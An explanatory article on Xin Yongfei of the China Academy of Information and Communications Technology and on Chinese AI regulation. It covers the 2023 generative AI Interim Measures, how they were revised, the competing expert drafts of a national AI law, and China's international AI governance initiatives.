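# Xin Yongfei of CAICT on Chinese AI Law and Platform Regulation

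## Who Xin Yongfei is and what CAICT does

Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) is a Chinese policy researcher, known as the head of the Policy and Economics Research Institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) that advises on policy, writes technical standards and tests products. Xin's views on artificial intelligence, internet platforms and data are therefore those of a policy adviser inside the state system, who cannot issue rules but works close to the people who can. That is the main reason for outsiders to read Xin. Xin Guobin (辛国斌), who has served as a vice-minister at MIIT, is a different person.

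Xin's career is best documented for 2017. *Xin Yongfei*, a short biography from that year by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, listed Xin as vice director of CAICT's "policy and economy research department", which appears to be the same institute under another English name. It also listed Xin as a senior engineer, a grade in China's system of professional titles. Xin sat on two expert advisory groups, one on communications business and management under an MIIT committee and one on internet applications, and on an equipment manufacturing committee at the China Institute of Communications, a professional society.

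Xin had by then carried out research projects for MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Xin had also taken part in policy work on Made in China 2025, the 2015 plan to move Chinese manufacturing into more advanced products, and Internet Plus, a programme of the same year to spread internet technology through older industries. This is all industrial policy work, and the officials who commission it mostly want to know how to make an industry grow. The ITU's list includes nothing on content control or competition law. Someone with that background may well ask first how much a new AI rule will burden the industry, though the biography alone is not enough to tell how Xin weighs the matter.

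The date of Xin's promotion from vice director to head is unclear, and so is whether Xin still holds the post in late 2026.

### CAICT, its ministry and the internet regulator

CAICT is a *shiye danwei*, a public institution that belongs to the state but is neither a government department nor a company. Its *新基建产品手册* (2020), a catalogue of its services for the government's "new infrastructure" programme, describes the academy as directly under MIIT and as supporting national strategies, plans, policies, standards, testing and certification. The catalogue was for local governments and firms and covered areas from 5G and the industrial internet to blockchain and AI.

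Trade press coverage shows the variety of CAICT's output. A list of CAICT news at DoNews, *中国信通院*, includes the academy's figures for phone shipments in China (21.86 million in September 2026, down 21.7 per cent from a year earlier), a report on the size of the wireless economy, and the ITU's recognition of a CAICT laboratory as a testing laboratory in 2022. In March 2023, two weeks before the government published its first draft rules for generative AI, CAICT also began building benchmarks for large AI models, on the grounds that most existing datasets and tests were in English.

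Outside China, CAICT is better known for its reports. It often publishes white papers on technical standards and new technologies, according to *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank that translates Chinese policy texts. One white paper, published before the launch of ChatGPT, covered AI-generated content and concentrated on its uses in online shopping, film and television, and news.

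This mix of jobs means CAICT's researchers know the products and firms in ways few ministry lawyers could. But CAICT also offers services to the industry whose rules it advises on, and a rule that calls for testing or certification can bring it work. This is a reason for some caution about its recommendations, though it doesn't prove bias.

MIIT plans and oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and much of the technology industry. In September 2026 it issued a new five-year plan for the information and communications sector (Wang, 2026, *未来5年，信息通信行业如何发展？*). Staff at the highest level move between the ministry and CAICT. That same month the State Council, China's cabinet, made Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, a vice-minister of MIIT (C114通信网, 2026, *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长*). Three days after that news, Yu spoke for the ministry at an industry exhibition in Beijing, calling for people to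 study in advance how AI will change communications networks and to respond actively (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*).

However, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the writing of China's AI rules, rather than MIIT. The CAC's main job is controlling online content. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the CAC the clear leader among the agencies, but said its position could weaken as regulation moves beyond content. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) had already described CAICT as the source of an approach to governing AI separate from the CAC's. A CAICT researcher explaining a CAC rule is therefore usually commenting on another agency's work, which MIIT has co-signed.

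Within CAICT, the Policy and Economics Research Institute covers economics and regulation. In 2017, the ITU listed Xin's fields as the development of the information and communications industry, high-technology policy, and the integration of digital technology with manufacturing. The institute's staff also comment on internet platforms. Its deputy director, Li Qiangzhi, told the business news service Yicai that the platform economy depends on large, medium and small firms working together (Yicai Global, *China Releases Action Plan to Promote Cooperation Among Firms in Platform Economy*).

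### How a rule is made

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes a "policy funnel" of four layers through which China makes AI rules. Foreign accounts often describe Chinese technology rules as orders from the top, but Sheehan argues against this for the first two binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for generating or altering text, images, sound and video with deep learning. In the funnel, events in the economy and society first create a need for policy. The ideology of the Communist Party and of President Xi Jinping then influences how officials understand the problem. Scholars, companies, journalists and think tanks debate remedies, and finally the ministries and Party bodies draft the text. Proposals can move back and forth between these layers, so the sequence below is simpler than the actual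 process.

The first stage is research. According to Sheehan, regulators responded to early worries about news feeds and face-swapping apps between 2017 and 2020 with stopgap measures, while asking policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to study the options. A CAICT researcher has the most room to contribute at this stage, because no agency has yet committed to a text. For example, in the debate on a proposed national AI law, *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out competing views on the law's aims and structure, and one of the paper's eight contributors, Cheng Ying, works at CAICT.

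The lead agency next publishes a full draft and sets a deadline for comments from firms, experts and the public. For the generative AI rules, the CAC allowed about a month, from 11 April to 10 May 2023, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》*. CAICT researchers can send comments like anyone else, but they probably have a better route through their own ministry, MIIT. The CAC alone issued the three drafts in the table below, while MIIT was among the signatories of all three final texts. MIIT had to form a view on each text before signing it, and it is CAICT's job to advise the ministry on such questions. Their exchanges at that stage are not public.

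| Rule | Draft | Final text signed | In force | Signatories of the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, Ministry of Public Security |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, MIIT, National Development and Reform Commission, ministries of Education, Science and Technology, and Public Security, National Radio and Television Administration |

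The third stage is the final text. A CAC meeting adopted the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed, according to the order at the head of the official text (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The heads of the seven agencies did not sign until July. Comments can matter a good deal at this stage. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, judged that the CAC and its partners had substantially revised the draft in response to public feedback.

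All three texts are rules that ministries and agencies can issue on their own authority. A national AI law would have to pass the legislature, either the National People's Congress or its standing committee, which would add more readings and give outsiders more chances to argue.

Sheehan names CAICT, along with an institute at Tsinghua University, as notable among the think tanks that feed into rule-making. That reputation is weaker evidence of influence than a phrase that can be traced from its author into the law. Sheehan gives an example of such a phrase from the technology company Tencent, which popularised the term "deep synthesis" in place of the more alarming "deepfakes" before regulators adopted it. Showing that Xin influenced a rule in the same way would require a proposal under Xin's name that came before the draft and then appeared in the rule's text.

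### Expert interpretation

After the authorities issue a rule, they explain it, often starting with a statement of their own. In the official question-and-answer text on the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials attributed the rule to instructions from Xi Jinping and the Party leadership, the spread of false information and other harms from generative AI, and the need to carry out existing laws on data and cybersecurity.

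An expert interpretation (专家解读) serves a similar purpose. It is an article signed by a specialist that explains a new rule and appears through the authority that issued the rule, or alongside it. CAICT staff regularly write this kind of commentary, on plans as well as rules. In late 2026 MIIT, the CAC and the planning agency issued a plan for a new generation of communications networks. Soon afterward, People's Posts and Telecommunications News (人民邮电报) published *中国信通院张海懿：加快融合网络创新发展，建强新一代通信网* (2026), by Zhang Haiyi of CAICT, in a series of expert comments on the plan. The article opens by calling the plan an important strategic step for the five-year period and beyond. This shows readers how the ministries want the industry to regard the plan, but not what Zhang might have drafted differently.

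Such articles are still useful evidence of official thinking. The provisions an author chooses to discuss are a fair sign of which ones the authority cares about. If the rule contains a vague term, the article may indicate how officials intend to read it, although that reading does not bind a court or even the regulator. An author who makes a particular effort to reassure companies about something has probably heard them complain about it.

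A CAICT researcher who explains a rule that MIIT has signed has little freedom to attack it in the same article, so the article reveals little about the researcher's private opinion. The text would look much the same whether the researcher agreed with every word or had argued for something else a few months earlier and lost. The researcher's name on the article also doesn't show that they helped write the rule.

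The publication date helps separate these possibilities. Sheehan notes that some state media articles appear before a decision and prepare the ground for it, while others appear afterwards and justify it. The same distinction applies to Xin's articles. An argument Xin made before a draft existed is better evidence of Xin's own judgement, and of possible influence, than the same argument made a week after the final text. But even an early article may repeat a position the ministry had already settled on in private.

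A further difficulty is that advisers and officials use much of the same vocabulary. "Development and security" is the official Chinese principle that the state should pursue economic and technical growth while controlling risk, without giving up one for the other. Its authority comes from the Communist Party. Xi Jinping told the Party's 19th National Congress in October 2017 that coordinating the two was a major principle of Party rule. Article 3 of the CAC's Interim Measures applies the principle to generative AI by committing the state to give development and security equal weight. The scholars debating an AI law start from almost the same words.

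Everyone in the system endorses the principle, so finding it in an article by Xin tells us very little about Xin. The principle also doesn't settle hard cases, such as whether a company must remove a risk before releasing a product or may release it and correct faults later. An adviser's real position is clearer from which duties the adviser would impose, on which firms, and when.

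## The 2023 rules on generative AI

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services were China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. No signed article by Xin interpreting the measures or discussing the balance between development and security in AI has been found, though Xin may well have written one. CAICT's position is the closest substitute, but it shouldn't be read as Xin's.

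CAICT set out that position in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety for industry, well after the government had settled the rules. Its preface describes a "development flywheel", in which innovation leads to new uses of AI and those uses prompt more innovation. CAICT argues that the AI industry can grow sustainably only if this flywheel has a "safety core". On this argument, a company has a commercial reason to pay for safety.

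Six days before the Interim Measures took effect, China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023) reported that officials and experts, including Sui Jing, MIIT's head of cybersecurity, were stressing the same balance. But the CAC wrote two quite different versions of its rule within three months. CAICT's argument would fit either version, so the differences between them are more informative than the argument.

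### From the April draft to the July text

The Japanese legal scholar Kawashima Fujio describes the draft of 11 April 2023 as extremely heavy on control, from the development of a model to the service built on it. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), Kawashima calls the July text a sudden turn towards innovation. The table gives the main changes, which Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun set out article by article in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023).

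| Subject | Draft of 11 April 2023 | Text published on 13 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Using generative AI to serve the public in China; research and internal use fall outside |
| Support for innovation | One short article | Two longer articles, which add shared computing power and public training data |
| Style of supervision | No general formula | "Inclusive and prudent", "classified and graded" |
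| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to guarantee it | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Security assessment and filing | All services, before they open to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
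| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities; no fixed period for retraining |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases suspension |

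The final rules changed the draft's scope less than summaries often suggest, since the draft also concerned services to the public. But the draft mentioned development as well as use, which left laboratories unsure whether it covered work on unreleased models. The final text drops the word "develop" and explicitly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that don't offer a service to the public in China. In their Chinese-language commentary, Duan, Cai and Jin judged that this greatly reduced the burden on research and reassured companies that wanted generative AI only to make their own staff more efficient.

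Removing the draft's fines mattered less, because they applied only where no other law provided a penalty and were small for a large technology company. PwC's commentary *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the new penalties as a preference for guiding companies to correct mistakes before punishing them. This is fair but incomplete, because regulators can still punish a provider under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the last of which allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual turnover.

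The phrase "effective measures" probably helped companies more than either of those changes. No developer can guarantee that everything a large language model writes is true, because the model produces likely text without checking it against the world. An ordinary factual error would have put a provider in breach of the draft, whereas the final text requires the provider to show that it made a serious effort.

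Public comments are only one possible reason for the change. The official question-and-answer text on the Measures quotes the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making group, which met on 28 April 2023, while the comment period was still open. The Politburo called for attention to developing general AI, creating an environment for innovation and preventing risk. MIIT and the state planning agency, whose work is mostly about growth, also signed the final text.

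The economic mood also favoured companies by July. Jia and Wang (2023) point out in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that Premier Li Qiang had encouraged the large technology firms only a day before the rules were published. CAICT may have argued for the softer version through MIIT, but the rules would probably have been softened anyway.

"Inclusive and prudent supervision" is the official term for giving a new technology room to grow while regulators watch for harm. "Classified and graded supervision" means setting duties by the type of service and its level of risk or size. Both phrases appear in Article 3, and neither imposes a duty. Article 16, however, directs the ministries to write classified and graded rules for particular fields.

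Industry welcomed the result. Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China told Yicai Global (*China's First Rules for AI-Generated Content Are More Relaxed Than Expected*) that the document recognised the importance of the whole AI content industry, and pointed to its support for shared computing power and public data platforms. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* was less enthusiastic, and treated control as the main purpose of the rules, with some room left for development.

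Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, makes the opposite criticism, that lenient regulation may leave gaps that lead to accidents. The exemption for internal use looks like one such gap. The Measures apply to a model only if the public can use it, regardless of what it can do, so a company could run a very capable system inside its own business without the CAC assessing it under these rules. An accident there, for example in a factory or a power network, could still hurt people outside the company. Other laws on workplace safety and cybersecurity would apply, but they were not written with generative AI in mind.

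CAICT's report concedes part of this. It says that AI risks are more varied than those of ordinary network or data security, that defences are still exploratory, that testing is harder, and that traditional management methods are difficult to adapt. CAICT responds with a framework of safety practices for companies. The framework would help firms that already want to be careful, but it does little about the firms Zhang's argument should make us worry about, which save money by skipping safety work.

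### The duties that remained

The revision left the political limits on content almost unchanged. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "socialist core values". It forbids them to generate content that incites subversion of state power or separatism, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as pornography, violent content and harmful false information.

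The ban on political content is worded more strictly than the provisions around it. On discrimination, the same article requires effective measures at each stage, from choosing the training data to running the service, whereas the banned political content must not appear at all. On a literal reading, a provider that took every reasonable precaution would still break the rule if its service produced a forbidden sentence.

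Legal scholars have objected to this. *A Red Flag*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology by two professors at Chinese law schools, places the Measures under a "principle of caution" that comes from political concerns. It describes the liability they impose as outcome-based, meaning that it depends on what the system produced, however careful the company was. Such liability is hard to reconcile with the aim of encouraging innovation, because a language model's output varies from one request to the next and users try to get round its filters. The safest course for a company is to make the model refuse whole subjects, including many questions it could lawfully answer. A large platform can afford reviewers and repeated testing, but a start-up may decide to stay out of the public market.

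Article 14 softens this somewhat. A provider that discovers unlawful content has to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the model and report the matter. This implies that some bad output will get through, and a lenient regulator can treat quick correction as enough. But this is at the regulator's discretion, so a company can't plan around it with much confidence. CAICT's preface does not address liability.

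Article 7 requires providers to use training data and any underlying model from lawful sources. They must not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal basis before using personal information. Article 8 requires them to set clear rules for labelling data, train the people who do it and spot-check their work. If the authorities inspect a provider, it must explain where its data came from, how much there is and how its algorithm works.

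Article 17 requires the security assessment and the filing only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase from older internet rules. The draft had required both for every public service, so the final rule is narrower on paper. In practice, the phrase is broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot, since such a product answers questions about news and politics and may have millions of users.

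### When an internal tool becomes a public service

Suppose an insurance company in Shanghai trains an existing language model further on old claims and lets its staff use it to draft letters. The Interim Measures do not apply at this stage, so they do not require the company to submit an assessment or filing to the CAC. The company must still obey the law on personal information, because the claims contain names and medical details. If the model writes something forbidden, Article 4 does not apply, although other laws may.

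The company then gives access to a few hundred independent brokers. This makes its position less certain because the Measures don't define "the public", as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures*. The brokers are a closed group under contract, which looks different from the public at large, but they are not employees either. A cautious company would ask the regulator before going further.

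Finally it puts the assistant into its mobile app, where anybody can use it. From this point the company is a provider, and the duties arrive together:

- If the assistant can influence opinion or mobilise people, the company carries out a security assessment and files its algorithm. An assistant that answers only questions about policies has a fair case for falling outside this duty; one that will discuss anything does not.
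- It takes on the legal responsibility of a content producer for what the assistant writes.
- It signs service agreements with registered users, tells the public whom the service is for, and takes steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on it.
- It protects what users type in, labels generated images and video, and sets up a channel for complaints.
- When unlawful output appears, it follows the steps in Article 14.

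The company trained its model while it was exempt and may have kept poor records of the training data. Once the service is public, an inspector can ask where the data came from, and consent to use data for handling a claim may not cover training a chatbot. A company that expects to offer its service to the public later therefore has good reason to follow Article 7 from the start, so the exemption gives it less freedom than the text implies.

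Qin Ruibiao (2024), of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, argues in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* that the Measures are rooted in an earlier kind of AI. They rely on risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency. Large models, however, are general-purpose, and one firm often supplies the model as a service while many others build products on it. The insurer may be unable to inspect the model it bought. The definition of a provider includes firms that offer generative AI through a programming interface, so the supplier and the insurer could both be responsible, and the Measures give little guidance on how to divide the blame.

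According to Bird & Bird, the rules cover overseas companies that serve the public in China, but not those that serve only users abroad. The firm adds that if a covered overseas company does not comply, the CAC can have other departments use technical measures against it.

### Filing and enforcement since August 2023

Eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. Asian Legal Business described these as the first models "approved" for registration, although filing (备案) in principle means giving the authorities information. If a company waits for the filing to go through before it opens its service, the procedure works much like a licence, and the company can't release a product first and correct its faults later.

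By August 2025 companies had filed 538 services, according to an official report. That is an average of about 22 a month after the first eight, so the filing requirement has not closed the market. The total is much weaker evidence of safety, because it leaves out applications that failed or were withdrawn and doesn't show how services behaved after filing. It also doesn't show whether the content rules have held back innovation, since nobody knows how many products companies dropped or restricted because of them.

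Technical standards have since filled in much of the detail. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final national standard on basic safety requirements for these services, *Cybersecurity Technology*. CSET notes in its introduction that the final version is much more detailed than an earlier draft, including procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A strict standard that companies ignore leaves the same gap as a lenient rule, so CSET's doubts support Zhang's concern in a different way.

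The government has also kept adding rules for particular services. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI that simulates a human companion. According to a University of Cologne blog post, the measures cover sustained emotional interaction and treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan describes China's approach as rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems as they arise. This approach suits "classified" supervision because each type of service gets its own duties. However, a harm usually has to become visible before a rule addresses it, which is too late for the accidents Angela Zhang discusses.

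MIIT's current programme gives some idea of what the industrial side of government means by security. Qianlong reported that vice-minister Xin Guobin listed four priorities for AI at a press conference in August 2026: the underlying technology, its applications, the business environment and safety. Under safety, he promised risk monitoring, a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, and research on detecting synthetic media and keeping models in line with human values. These are mostly engineering tasks of the kind CAICT's own report is concerned with, and are quite different from the political content rules that take up so much of Article 4.

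## The proposed AI law and international AI rules

An AI law would be a single statute from China's legislature covering artificial intelligence in general, whereas the Interim Measures cover one type of service. No known article or speech by Xin covers such a law or international AI rules, so Xin's view of whether China needs an AI law, and how soon, is unknown.

The nearest evidence is a short signed article from May 2024 in which Xin's colleague Cheng Ying argued for an AI law. Cheng is a senior engineer at CAICT's Policy and Economics Research Institute, which Xin is known for heading. The article is part of the collection by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Two months earlier, Cheng had helped write one of the two best-known drafts of such a law. The article shows that someone at the institute could make these arguments in public, but it reveals little about the institute as a whole and nothing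 about Xin.

### Cheng Ying's case for a law

Cheng argues that Chinese AI is among the world's leaders but still catching up, so rules that treat all AI alike could slow it further. He or she therefore wants the law to single out "high-risk AI" and foundation models (large models that other products build on), taking into account how people use a system, what it can do and how many users it has. The state should loosen its control over other AI. Cheng also wants a broad statute with little detail. Separate laws would cover fields such as self-driving cars and medicine, and companies could test products in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

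The most specific proposal, from Cheng, would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment, as long as the use transforms the work, does not interfere with the work's normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Cheng reports, without giving figures, that Chinese developers mostly train on foreign open-source datasets because Chinese collections draw largely on local government portals and news sites. Copyright keeps richer material, such as CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, out of these collections.

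If a chatbot trained on a publisher's journals answers questions that people used to buy those journals to answer, the publisher loses money even though the chatbot never reprints an article. The last condition in Cheng's wording would leave the courts to decide whether such harm is unreasonable.

Cheng would also give small companies simpler filing, fewer items to register and help with the cost of testing. A large company can afford compliance staff, so identical duties tend to protect it from new competitors. This argument is sound for paperwork but weaker for safety, because a company with ten employees can reach as many patients with a medical chatbot as a large one can, especially if it builds on somebody else's model.

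Cheng objects that current rules put most of the liability on the service provider, the company that offers the product to the public, although it often has little control over the underlying model. Cheng argues that the law should divide liability between the model's developer and those who build on it, exempt open-source models, and protect companies that delete unlawful content once someone notifies them.

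### The two expert drafts

A research group led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published version 1.0 of its Model Law in August 2023. DigiChina published an English version, *Translation* (2023). By May 2024 the group had produced version 2.0, which Zhou Hui of CASS explained in the same collection as Cheng's article. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a competing text, usually known as the scholars' draft. Six of its seven authors work at universities, and the seventh is Cheng. Neither draft has official status.

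The table compares the two with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which Chinese scholars use as their main foreign reference.

| Subject | Model Law, version 2.0 | Scholars' draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting of risks | A "negative list" of restricted activities | Extra duties for "critical AI" | Bans on a few uses; heavy duties for high-risk uses and the most powerful general models |
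| Main control | Licence for listed activities; filing for other services above a set number of users | Risk assessment, disclosure of risks and emergency planning for critical AI | Checks before a high-risk product goes on sale, which companies often carry out themselves |
| Liability | Relief for companies that took due care | Falls on the company that builds on a model; the model's developer owes a duty of care; relief for companies that complied | Fines for breaches; other laws deal with compensation |
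| Open source | Possible relief from liability if the software is free | Exempt if free | Partly exempt |
| Support for industry | Special AI zones, shared computing power, tax credits for spending on safety | Shared computing power and public data, tax credits, priority in government purchasing | Sandboxes and lighter burdens for small companies |
| Copyright in training data | Statutory licences and fair use | Free use on conditions, with the source marked | Developers must respect owners' opt-outs |

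Under the Model Law, a company needs a licence before it develops or offers anything on the negative list. Anything else needs no licence, but a service must file with the authorities once it has enough users. Smaller services and pure development work need not file. Zhou justifies this design by arguing that vague risk grades would leave companies unable to predict their costs. A list is clearer, but it can only contain dangers that officials have already thought of, and the number of users is a poor measure of the rest, since an AI system that controls a chemical plant may have only a dozen users.

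The scholars' draft instead defines three kinds of AI as critical: AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting, says the authorities would adjust the grading as the technology changes.

This design would close part of the gap that the Interim Measures leave for internal systems. The scholars' draft applies to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in China, and its extra duties fall on the developers and providers of critical AI. A firm that supplied a model for running a power network would have these duties even if the public never used the system, but a power company that merely used the model would not. The drafters also want to exempt pure scientific research, so the law might not cover a dangerous experiment that produced no product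 or service. The Model Law is stricter here because it requires a licence for listed research as well.

On liability, the scholars' draft does not fit well with what Cheng, who co-wrote it, wrote two months later. According to Zhang Linghan, the party that builds on a foundation model should bear legal responsibility, and the model's developer should only have to take appropriate care. But the party that builds on the model is often the service provider that Cheng considers overburdened. If the draft does not fully represent even Cheng's views, there is even less reason to assume it represents Xin's.

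Zhang Linghan also wants to spare companies administrative and criminal liability if they have complied with the rules. This would reward firms that invest in compliance, but it could also let a company avoid punishment when it followed a rule it knew no longer dealt with the risk. Victims might still sue the company for compensation.

Chinese writers draw opposite lessons from the EU. Cheng cites the AI Act as a precedent for restraint, because most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. Wang Yi of CASS, in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), mentions the criticism that the Act's strict risk grading makes it harder for small companies to innovate. Both descriptions are accurate, since the Act imposes few duties on most AI products and many on the rest. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, would borrow from the EU selectively. They recommend general provisions followed by specific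 ones and clear minimum safety requirements, and warn against treating every AI question as a security question.

### One law soon, or small rules revised often

The case for passing an AI law soon starts with the defects of the current rules. Wang argues that China's AI provisions are scattered across many laws and have no common purpose, so they leave some things unregulated and regulate others twice. Both problems appear in the existing rules. A companion chatbot falls under the generative AI rules, the 2026 measures on simulated companions and the personal information law, while purely internal systems can escape the AI rules altogether. Zhou adds that the current rules rank too low in China's legal hierarchy and are limited in what they can cover and in the regulatory tools they can provide.

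The point about legal rank is the strongest argument for a statute. Ministries in China cannot create a new licence through their own rules, so the Model Law's licensing system would need at least a regulation from the State Council. Ministries also cannot make an exception to copyright, so the CAC and MIIT cannot give developers the right to train on CNKI, however much they improve their measures.

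In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University argues for patience because the wider effects of a new technology may not be visible for about ten years. Yao recommends "moving fast in small steps". Lawyers call the current version of this the "small-incision" approach, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in self-driving cars and financial AI, where local pilot projects developed into national standards.

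Jiang Xiaojuan, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, doubts that general laws should be the main tool for governing AI. In *分布式AI治理* (2025), Jiang argues that regulators understand complicated uses of AI far less well than the people working with them, and that centralised systems take too long to build. Jiang would rely more on groups of companies and developers that use technical means to hold one another to shared rules. Reputation, competition and professional standards would motivate them, while the state would still deal with serious threats to safety and ethics. However, a company with no reputation to lose has little reason to join such a group.

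The stability of AI's risks matters a great deal to this dispute. Zhao Jingwu, who also helped write the scholars' draft, and Zhou Ruijue argued in May 2024 that the risks of generative AI were settling into known types, so legislators could turn to a unified system. That argument has become harder to maintain, because a statute built around the chatbots of 2024 would already need revision. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) described AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI in robots as moving rapidly into practical use.

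Cheng's preference for a broad law with few details is a compromise that most of the participants could probably accept. But a law vague enough to last may change very little. China could get much of the benefit by amending the copyright law and settling who is liable when a model causes harm, leaving the rest to rules that ministries can rewrite in months. The remaining argument for a comprehensive law is coordination. Zhou wants a designated AI authority to stop agencies from regulating the same thing repeatedly. Cheng would only leave room for such a body, which is a more comfortable position because Cheng's academy belongs to one of the competing ministries.

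### Where legislation stands

As of December 2026, China still has no single AI law. The State Council announced in its plan for 2023 that it was preparing to submit a draft to the standing committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), and many scholars expected a law within a few years. BABL AI's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* reported that NPC delegates had formally proposed a comprehensive law and that the standing committee had listed it for preliminary review in its 2025 work plan. Such a listing lets work start but does not commit the legislature to a date.

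The legislature then took a smaller step in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law, China's basic law on online security, to mention AI for the first time, with effect from January 2026. An's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom* listed the main proposals as support for basic research and key technologies, better infrastructure, stronger ethical standards and tighter safety regulation. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported that the wider amendment also refined the provisions on legal liability. The AI provisions are mostly statements of what the state will support or improve. They give ministries a firmer legal basis for new rules but replace very little of what an AI law would do, because they set no risk tiers and don't address the copyright problem.

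Pressure for a full law has continued. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, issued the same month, called for better laws and regulations on AI (Cao, 2026, *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*). In the Party's legal newspaper in December, Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, urged faster legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

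The most informative recent statement came from Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the NPC's Legislative Affairs Commission. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April that Wang had set out new priorities in a journal article while keeping to earlier policy. MLex called the approach "tailored", which suggests that officials still prefer specific rules, but an article by a division chief isn't a decision. In June, an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, *中國人工智能立法* (2026), said that China had clearly committed itself to more legislative research and would move on to drafting. Its author worried that the drafters might simply work through a list of feared harms in response to public anxiety, and treat very different systems as the same.

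Meanwhile, the ministries have continued to make rules. In April 2026 the government issued measures on ethics review for AI, which build on a 2023 system of ethics review for science and technology in general. That system requires a second review by outside experts for some AI projects, including highly autonomous systems in situations that could endanger people. Ethics review can therefore apply to a project before any product exists, which the Interim Measures cannot. But Cheng reported in 2024 that companies struggled to distinguish ethics review from the assessment of large models and wanted a single procedure. Separate ethics measures for AI may make that confusion worse.

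### Rules between countries

China's official position on international rules comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It calls for AI that puts people first, and supports talks within the United Nations on a new international body to govern the technology. Huanqiu reported in *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024) that in July 2024 a conference in Shanghai issued a declaration on AI governance, and that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. Capacity here means the skills, equipment and data that poorer countries need to use AI. A year later China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

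China's interest in the UN is practical as well as principled. Developing countries have most of the votes there, whereas the United States and its allies dominate smaller groups such as the G7. The argument for including developing countries is still good, because they will live with the effects of AI systems they had no part in designing. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so they cannot make a company share a model or a government export chips.

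CAICT's work on standards is closest to the government's position. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published a report in November 2024 that treated UN and other multilateral talks as the main channels for governing AI. Hu Naying, Yang Fan and colleagues (2025) later wrote a report on global AI standards for the conference. Five of the seven writers came from CAICT's AI institute, which is separate from Xin's. Contributors included Huawei, Lenovo, SenseTime, the British Standards Institution and an EU project on standards in China.

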